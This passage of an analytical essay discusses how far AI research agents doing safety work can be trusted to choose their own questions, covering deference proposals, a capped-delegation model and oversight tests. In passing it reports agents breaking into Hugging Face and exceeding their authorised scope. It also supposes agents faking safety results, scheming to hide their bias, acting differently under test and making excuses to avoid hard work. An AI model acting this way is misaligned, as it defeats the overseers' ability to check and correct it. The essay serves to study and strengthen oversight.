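However, agents built on similar models did several times better in Station than in other systems, and better still when they had to stop and reconsider. The wording of Fujimura's instructions changed which questions his agents judged worth asking. The agents' failure to ask good questions therefore comes partly from their working environment, which people can change without waiting for a better model.

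Training is harder to rule out as a cause. Kirgis and colleagues link their agents' behaviour to a known weakness of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. Training on narrow tasks may have caused this weakness, but none of these studies compared models trained in different ways.

Data is also scarce because people usually choose the research question themselves. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), the system proposes hypotheses and a scientist normally edits them and selects one, though the system also has a mode in which the agent selects its own. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) notes that nearly all existing benchmarks grade only the end of the process. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that the final result doesn't show whether a failed run came from a bad choice or from bad execution of a good one.

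A more direct test would vary only the mandate. A laboratory could take a task with a flawed benchmark, tell 100 agents to raise the score, and tell another 100 to find out whether the score measures what it should. If five agents in the first group and 60 in the second reported the flaw, the narrow task would be suppressing an ability the agents have. If only five in each group reported it, the agents would mostly lack the ability. The laboratory would also need to repeat the test with a sound benchmark, since agents asked to look for a flaw might invent one.

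In the meantime, giving agents a fixed question probably loses a little on each task. Six of the 24 extra proposals from Station scored at least 3 out of 5. An expert can read 24 short proposals in perhaps a day, while carrying them all out could take months of computing. A laboratory can therefore keep its agents on narrow tasks and still ask them what they would study instead, as long as it has someone who can tell which proposals are worth pursuing.

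## How a mandate can be widened as trust grows

A laboratory that asks its agents what they would study instead of their assigned tasks has taken a small step towards an open mandate. To go further, it needs evidence that the agents would use more freedom well. Proposals for widening mandates differ mainly in what counts as evidence.

### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith would automate empirical alignment research first. Experiments can test this research, so he is fairly optimistic that laboratories can automate it to the standard of top human experts. Agents could then do a huge amount of it, including research on how to evaluate conceptual work. On this plan, a laboratory would widen the agents' mandate because it had become better at checking their work.

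Suppose staff want to know whether AI debate helps people judge arguments that are too hard for them. Agents could run hundreds of experiments on questions with known answers. In each, one AI system argues for the true answer and another argues for a false one, and a person who doesn't know the subject judges between them. The agents could vary the rules and keep the versions that most often lead the judge to the truth. Carlsmith also suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether a new method helps those people. Philosophers agree often enough about which work is good that philosophy can supply some of the test cases.

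Carlsmith argues that developers could build an automated conceptual researcher without doing much conceptual research first, just as they wouldn't necessarily need to do a lot of physics to build an AI system that can do physics. The comparison is fair as far as ability goes, but physicists can check such a system's results by experiment, and a laboratory can't do that with conceptual work. It would have to assume that a method that worked on philosophy exercises also works on something like a new theory of how AI systems might deceive people. Carlsmith concedes that these experiments are harder to run in the fields most like conceptual alignment research.

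Anthropic has a related hope for its April experiment. If agents found much better ways for a weak model to teach a strong one, and these methods worked across many subjects, the company could use them to train agents to evaluate fuzzier tasks, such as Claude's ability to scope research projects. In that example, people would judge, imperfectly, how well various projects were scoped, and the training would ideally produce an agent with better judgement than theirs.

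However, nobody could calculate the performance gap recovered for such an agent, because there is no answer key for scoping research. Anthropic would have to trust a method because it had worked on tasks that do have an answer key. In April, one of the two methods Anthropic moved from chat to code made performance worse, and judging chat replies is probably more like judging code than like scoping a research project.

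### Comparing agents with the people they would replace

The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer (2025) argues in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* that people can train an AI system to do research they don't know how to do themselves, because they only have to recognise good ways of improving one's beliefs. Many critics of automated alignment research argue that such training is impossible. In Clymer's proposal, developers would reward agents for updating sensibly on evidence and identifying important uncertainties, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions so that agents don't simply learn to agree with them. To decide whether to deploy a model, the laboratory would have several agents, trained under slightly different conditions, do many months' worth of research, debate the question and give a joint answer.

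Clymer's standard is that the agents reach better conclusions than people would without them. He would hand over a piece of safety work if the agents were more capable than the people they replace at everything the work requires, and if they would remain about as safe as they appeared in tests for as long as the work lasts. He expects safety to be harder to verify than capability. The comparison with people is sensible, since human researchers also make mistakes, leak secrets and seek their colleagues' approval. But copies of one agent, unlike a laboratory's staff, might all go wrong in the same way at the same time. Clymer therefore wants a varied population of agents that monitor each other.

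A laboratory can also hand over its research without deciding to. In one of Clymer's examples, a researcher still has to approve each deployment, but agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day. The researcher would have to review 5,000 eight-hour working days of research each day, and can no longer tell whether the agents are producing fake safety results.

Commenters on Clymer's essay were not convinced. One pointed out that critics who call AI research "slop" mean bad work that is hard to tell from good work. Clymer answered that agents trained to improve their own work would find such errors to the extent that people do. This training would help little with hard-to-supervise tasks, where the people grading the agents miss the errors too.

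Another exchange was about how much freedom agents need to be useful. One commenter thought that agents that could do week-long machine learning tasks but had no interesting ideas could speed up safety work by five to ten times. A critic replied that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work. The arithmetic roughly supports the critic. Even if agents finished their part instantly, they would need to do 80% of the work for a fivefold speed-up and 90% for a tenfold one, and more if people had to spend time explaining tasks or correcting mistakes. The case for widening mandates therefore gets stronger as agents get faster, because a larger share of the remaining time goes to work they aren't allowed to do.

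Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* treats the freedom given to AIs as a matter of degree. Under full deference, a laboratory trusts its AI systems with everything and would be in trouble if they turned out to be badly misaligned. But it could also defer on some tasks and keep control of others, and Redwood expects this partial deference to matter well before full deference. For example, people might keep making the strategic decisions until a later generation of agents was good enough to make them.

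Full deference would involve an extremely open mandate, such as working out how to handle the arrival of more powerful AI in line with people's preferences. Redwood imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of agents working for months at perhaps 50 times human speed. It wants the result to be about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers had done the work. It recommends using agents only slightly more capable than the job requires, since more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee.

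Redwood hopes that these agents need only be good enough to make their successors more aligned and wiser. If the agents get a good start and have about a month's lead over outside dangers, Redwood estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that their chance of managing the risks is perhaps over 90%. It is fairly confident that such a self-correcting process exists but unsure how easily a laboratory could start one, and it warns that deferring to AI in a rush would be hugely risky.

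### Funding bodies and discretion

Bowkis and colleagues describe a late stage of automation in which people act like a funding body. The plan they examine gives agents the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that a laboratory could tell when this had happened, because many of those tasks are hard to supervise. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute picked scientists who already had a record of choosing questions, but the laboratory would have no such record for its agents.

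The late stage also changes who draws the conclusions. Early on, people put together the overall safety assessment, in some cases by surveying research staff. Later, agents assemble more of it, using concepts that people find increasingly unfamiliar. A laboratory doesn't have to make both changes at once, and could let agents choose what to study while people still decide what the results imply about deploying the next model.

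A funding body can read only a small part of the research it pays for. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that capture what was learned. A separate agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. If it correctly predicted the conclusions of 90 out of 100 papers after reading five studies, staff could spend most of their checking time on those five. But a good score would show only that the five studies preserved the papers' conclusions, which might all be wrong.

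Some philosophical work on trust and rules suggests another argument for a wider mandate. The principle that an assistant shouldn't give in to a mistaken user, for example, doesn't settle what to do if the user is half right or wants a story in which the mistake is true. Kate Vredenburgh similarly argues that officials in bureaucracies need discretion because no rule covers every exceptional case. An agent with a narrow mandate can test a model against a fixed standard, but it needs some freedom to interpret and refine that standard to work out what should count as a violation.

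The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists can rely on results they haven't checked because their community holds its members to account. She doubts that anyone can trust an AI system in this sense, since nobody can hold it responsible. A defender of AI discretion might answer that other properties can justify trust in place of accountability. The system would have to handle cases the rules leave open, do so predictably, and let people correct it when they find a mistake.

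This argument is right that a laboratory can't eliminate discretion. Even the agent told to "run this experiment" had to decide whether an ambiguous reply counted as giving in. The argument is less convincing as a reason to grant more discretion, because the laboratory still has to find out whether the agent handles unusual cases predictably. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which can hide the mistakes that people would need to correct.

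### What the laboratories have widened so far

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company intends to follow its "research intern" with an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher would work under human supervision on deep learning and alignment. For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

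So far, OpenAI's agents do far more of the research work but don't decide much more about its direction. By mid-August 2026, the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's breakdown of agent output by type of activity showed growth in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

OpenAI also reports that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A fall in this rate is not by itself a good reason to widen a mandate, because it could mean either that agents need less help or that people have stopped reading their work. A laboratory could tell the difference by having a second researcher review a random sample of the runs in which nobody intervened. OpenAI's figures also cover only tasks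 whose outcome it could establish, so they are mostly evidence about checkable work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Fifteen months later, models had saturated the benchmark. Reproducing results is an important research skill, but it involves almost no choosing of which question to study.

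Anthropic has also compared how well models and its researchers choose the next step in a research session, according to a summary by gentic.news. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step takes more judgement than rerunning someone's code, but the research question has already been set. The win rate also counts a slightly worse step and a disastrous one as equal losses. According to the same summary, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and seeing when an approach is a dead end, which are the decisions an open mandate would hand to the model.

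### How much freedom to give a biased agent

Economists have a standard model for deciding how much freedom to give someone who knows more than their employer but wants something slightly different. Suppose an agent knows what fraction of this month's computing budget a laboratory should spend on new questions, and the laboratory doesn't. Call that fraction θ, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent prefers to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. The laboratory's loss is the squared difference between what the agent spends and θ. The laboratory can't reward the agent or check its reasons, so it can only restrict the agent's choices.

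If the agent has no freedom, the laboratory does best to fix spending at 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the agent has full freedom, including the freedom to go over budget, it always spends b too much, so the loss is b², which is 0.040 when b is 0.2.

The laboratory can do better with a cap, c. The agent then spends what it likes up to c, and exactly c if it would like to spend more. The average loss is:

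loss = b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³) / 3

The first term covers the months when the agent gets what it wants, and the second covers those when it hits the cap. As the cap rises, the loss changes at a rate of b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. For b up to 1/2, this cap is the best rule of any kind in the model and reduces the loss to b² − 4b³/3. With b = 0.2, the cap is 0.8 and the loss is 0.029.

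A cap works because the laboratory learns something about θ when the agent hits it. An agent with a bias of 0.2 hits a cap of 0.8 only when θ is above 0.6. The average value of θ in those cases is 0.8, so the cap is also the laboratory's best guess of θ.

| Agent's bias (b) | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with no freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.083 |
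| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The model supports widening a mandate gradually as the agent's bias shrinks, but the laboratory needs to know the bias accurately. If it sets a cap of 0.8 for an agent whose bias is really 0.4, the loss is 0.088, which is more than the loss from giving the agent no freedom.

Uncertainty about the bias is a reason for a tighter cap. Suppose b is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The best cap is then 1 − √0.08, or about 0.72, whereas it would be 0.8 if b were known to equal its average of 0.2. The cap is lower under uncertainty because large biases do disproportionate damage. A scheming agent makes the problem worse, since it could behave as if its bias were small until the laboratory raised the cap.

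The model also assumes that the agent knows the right answer. Suppose it has a bias of 0.2 and also estimates θ with random errors that it doesn't allow for, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The expected loss under full freedom is then 0.040 + 0.0625, or about 0.10, which is again worse than under no freedom. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues seemed to have this kind of problem when deciding whether to give up on an approach.

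A more basic difficulty is that research questions can't be ordered on a scale. A laboratory can let an agent spend up to 80% of a budget, but it can't let the agent choose "any question up to this one". It also can't list the options, because the most valuable reframings may be ones that nobody on the staff has thought of. It can instead cap what it knows how to measure, such as compute, time and permissions, and let the agent choose its question within those limits.

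### What 300 clean tasks can show

A laboratory has to estimate an agent's bias and competence from its record, and most of that record will come from narrow tasks. Suppose an agent completes 300 of them without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

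This calculation assumes that the 300 tasks are independent and typical of the work the agent will do next. If the agent had to raise a score in 290 of them and choose a question in only ten, the laboratory has only ten tasks' worth of evidence about choosing questions. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

Staff also have to notice the failures. A held-out test may catch nearly all of them on a narrow task, but on an open task a badly chosen question may look reasonable for years. The table gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, for different shares of failures that staff would notice.

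| Clean tasks of the relevant kind | Staff notice every failure | Staff notice half | Staff notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 19% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% | no limit |

An agent's record on narrow tasks is still of some use in deciding whether to give it an open mandate. The record can show whether the agent respects access controls, reports failed experiments and avoids cheating when it has the chance. An agent that does badly at these shouldn't get an open mandate, which would have ruled out the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But an agent can do well at all of them and still be unable to tell an important question from a trivial one.

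### Tests with known answers

To learn how an agent would handle an open mandate, a laboratory needs open tasks for which it already knows what good work looks like. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that people completed after the model's training data cutoff. The agent would receive a project's notes, code and intermediate documents up to some point, then continue the work. The laboratory would compare the agent's progress with that of human researchers.

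The best cases for testing whether an agent can reframe a question are past projects in which the team changed its own question. The emergent misalignment study would suit a model trained before the study was published. The laboratory would give the agent the plan for the self-knowledge experiment and the studied model's rating of 40 for its own alignment, then see whether the agent looked for misbehaviour outside coding or dismissed the rating as noise.

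The test also needs projects in which the team was right to keep its question. Suppose a laboratory uses 50 of these and 50 that needed a new question. An agent that always proposes a new question would get half of the 100 projects right, and so would one that never does. An agent has to do well on both groups to show judgement.

Suitable projects will be hard to find because each new model is trained on more of the published literature. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some experiments on weaker models with earlier training cutoffs, which would leave more projects to choose from but require the laboratory to assume that the results apply to stronger models. Clymer proposes training a model without the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 and checking how much of it the agents rediscover, though a laboratory could afford few such tests. One critic adds that a model could distinguish real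 research from work that people already know how to evaluate unless its knowledge were drastically limited, and that such limits might severely impair its ability to do research.

Other tests would show whether people can supervise open work. Carlsmith proposes one in which physicists who don't know string theory would use an AI system to reproduce recent results that developers had kept out of its training data. String theorists already know the answers, so they could tell whether the system had misled the other physicists.

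Suppose non-experts accept nine out of ten sound analyses but also eight out of ten unsound ones. Their approval is then only 1.1 times as likely for a sound analysis as for an unsound one, so it is very weak evidence that an analysis is sound. If a new oversight method reduced their acceptance of unsound analyses to two out of ten, approval would be 4.5 times as likely for a sound one. A laboratory could require a ratio of that size before letting agents choose questions that its staff can't judge unaided.

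Bowkis and colleagues also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with help from other agents. The contest would supply the number missing from the calculation about clean tasks, which is the share of failures that the laboratory notices. If the second team finds 30 of 100 hidden errors, the laboratory should assume that it notices at most about 30% of failures. The true share could be lower, because people choose which errors to plant and may not think of the kinds that agents make by themselves.

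Redwood Research expects behavioural tests to help developers improve their methods, but not to provide high assurance. The real work would last longer and involve far more agents than any affordable test. Some of it, such as building a more capable successor, would be too dangerous to try as a test. Redwood suggests using cheap tests for everyday improvements and occasionally running expensive, more accurate ones. Developers would have to avoid tuning their agents to the expensive tests to keep those tests an independent check.

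### Arrangements between narrow and open

A laboratory can use several arrangements that give an agent some say over the question without giving it an open mandate.

| Arrangement | What the agent may decide | What people have to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right to dispute the question | whether to object to the task | whether the objection is sound | agents may object to tasks that are just hard |
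| A reserved share of the budget | what to study with, say, 5% of the computing | which results deserve more | agents may relabel ordinary work |
| An open question under tight permissions | the question and the measure | a written argument | the agent can't run the experiments that would settle it |
| Proposals with checkable predictions | the frame, if it predicts new results | whether the predictions test the proposal | some good reframings have no early test |

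The right to dispute a question is probably the easiest to introduce, because the original task stays in place until someone accepts the objection. How much staff time it wastes depends on how many objections are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty, and agents object to 80% of the faulty tasks and 10% of the sound ones. Staff receive 135 objections, of which 40 are right. At half an hour each, they can review them all in about 68 hours, which is little time for finding 40 faulty tasks.

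Agents may also use objections to avoid difficult work. The agent that failed to build an alarm and then argued that none was possible could have been making an excuse. The laboratory could require agents to state what evidence would disprove each objection, and have another agent look for that evidence.

Reserving a share of the budget for open projects lets agents pursue their own questions and gives the laboratory a record of how well they choose, which it cannot get by assigning only narrow tasks. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% would take 29 open projects without a failure, provided that staff noticed every failure.

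A laboratory can give an agent an open question under tight permissions, then relax those permissions in steps. For instance, it can allow small experiments on an isolated machine once staff have read the proposal. Carlsmith describes a looser version in which agents continue their research while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only if they find a problem. This avoids delays, but it works only if people can read fast enough to find problems before they matter.

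Agents can also turn open proposals into predictions. Suppose an agent claims that the sycophancy score mixes two behaviours, and predicts the results of 20 new experiments with 80% confidence in each. Staff who think sycophancy is a single behaviour give each prediction a 50% chance. The laboratory can compare the two views by their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction comes true, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The staff will score 0.25 whatever the results. If 16 of the agent's predictions come true, it will score 0.16. If only ten do, it will score 0.34, which is worse than guessing at 50%.

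Staff should choose at least some of the experiments, so that the agent can't pick only those whose outcomes everyone already expects. Requiring predictions would also have excluded the 2019 argument about learned goals by Hubinger and colleagues, which came without experiments. A laboratory that requires predictions therefore still needs to reserve some of the agent's work for ideas that nobody can test yet.

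These arrangements work better together than alone. A laboratory could give every agent the right to object and require predictions wherever possible, then use the reserved share for the most promising remaining ideas. If the agents' choices turned out well, the laboratory could raise the share from 5% to 10%, a change much easier to reverse than a complete handover.

### When to narrow again

Before a laboratory widens a mandate, it should decide what would make it narrow the mandate again. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on the agents will be tempted to explain each failure away.

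A laboratory could narrow the mandate if failures become much more common than the agent's record suggested. If the true failure rate is 1%, three or more failures in 50 tasks will occur only about 1.4% of the time. A laboratory that sees three could return the agent to narrow tasks while it investigates. A single serious failure, such as falsified results, should be enough to narrow the mandate.

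Staff may also become worse at judging the work, even if the agents stay the same. If reviewers used to find 60 of 100 planted errors and now find only 30, their approval is weaker evidence that the work is sound than it was when the laboratory widened the mandate. The research might have become more complex, or there might be too much of it to review. In either case, the laboratory can give agents fewer open questions until reviewers catch up.

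A new model should normally start with a narrower mandate than its predecessor ended with. Its developers may have improved its research skills while making it worse in other ways, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent but less reliable at staying within its authorised scope. Repeating the tests for every model is expensive, but the predecessor's record only covers how a different model behaved.

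OpenAI tightened limits in response to the Hugging Face incident, although it restricted training and permissions, not the agents' research questions. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, then resumed only some of this work, under stronger controls. In August it imposed further restrictions on Astra-class models. Over the following week, the computing used for training and experiments with those models fell by 59.2%, while the computing used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

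Research moved to wherever the new rules didn't apply. The same could happen if a laboratory withdrew an open mandate from one model, because staff might give its questions to another model with a shorter record. It would be safer to apply the restriction to the type of task, so that any agent has to pass the tests before choosing research directions.

A mandate also gets harder to narrow the longer it stays wide. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with technical problems, but attendance fell as coding agents got better at solving them, and one team has stopped holding sessions. That does little harm in technical support. If the same happened to decisions about research directions, a laboratory might have nobody on its staff ready to take those decisions back. It could guard against this by having people make a random 5% of these decisions without seeing the agents'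 recommendations. They would stay in practice, and the laboratory could later compare their choices with the agents'.
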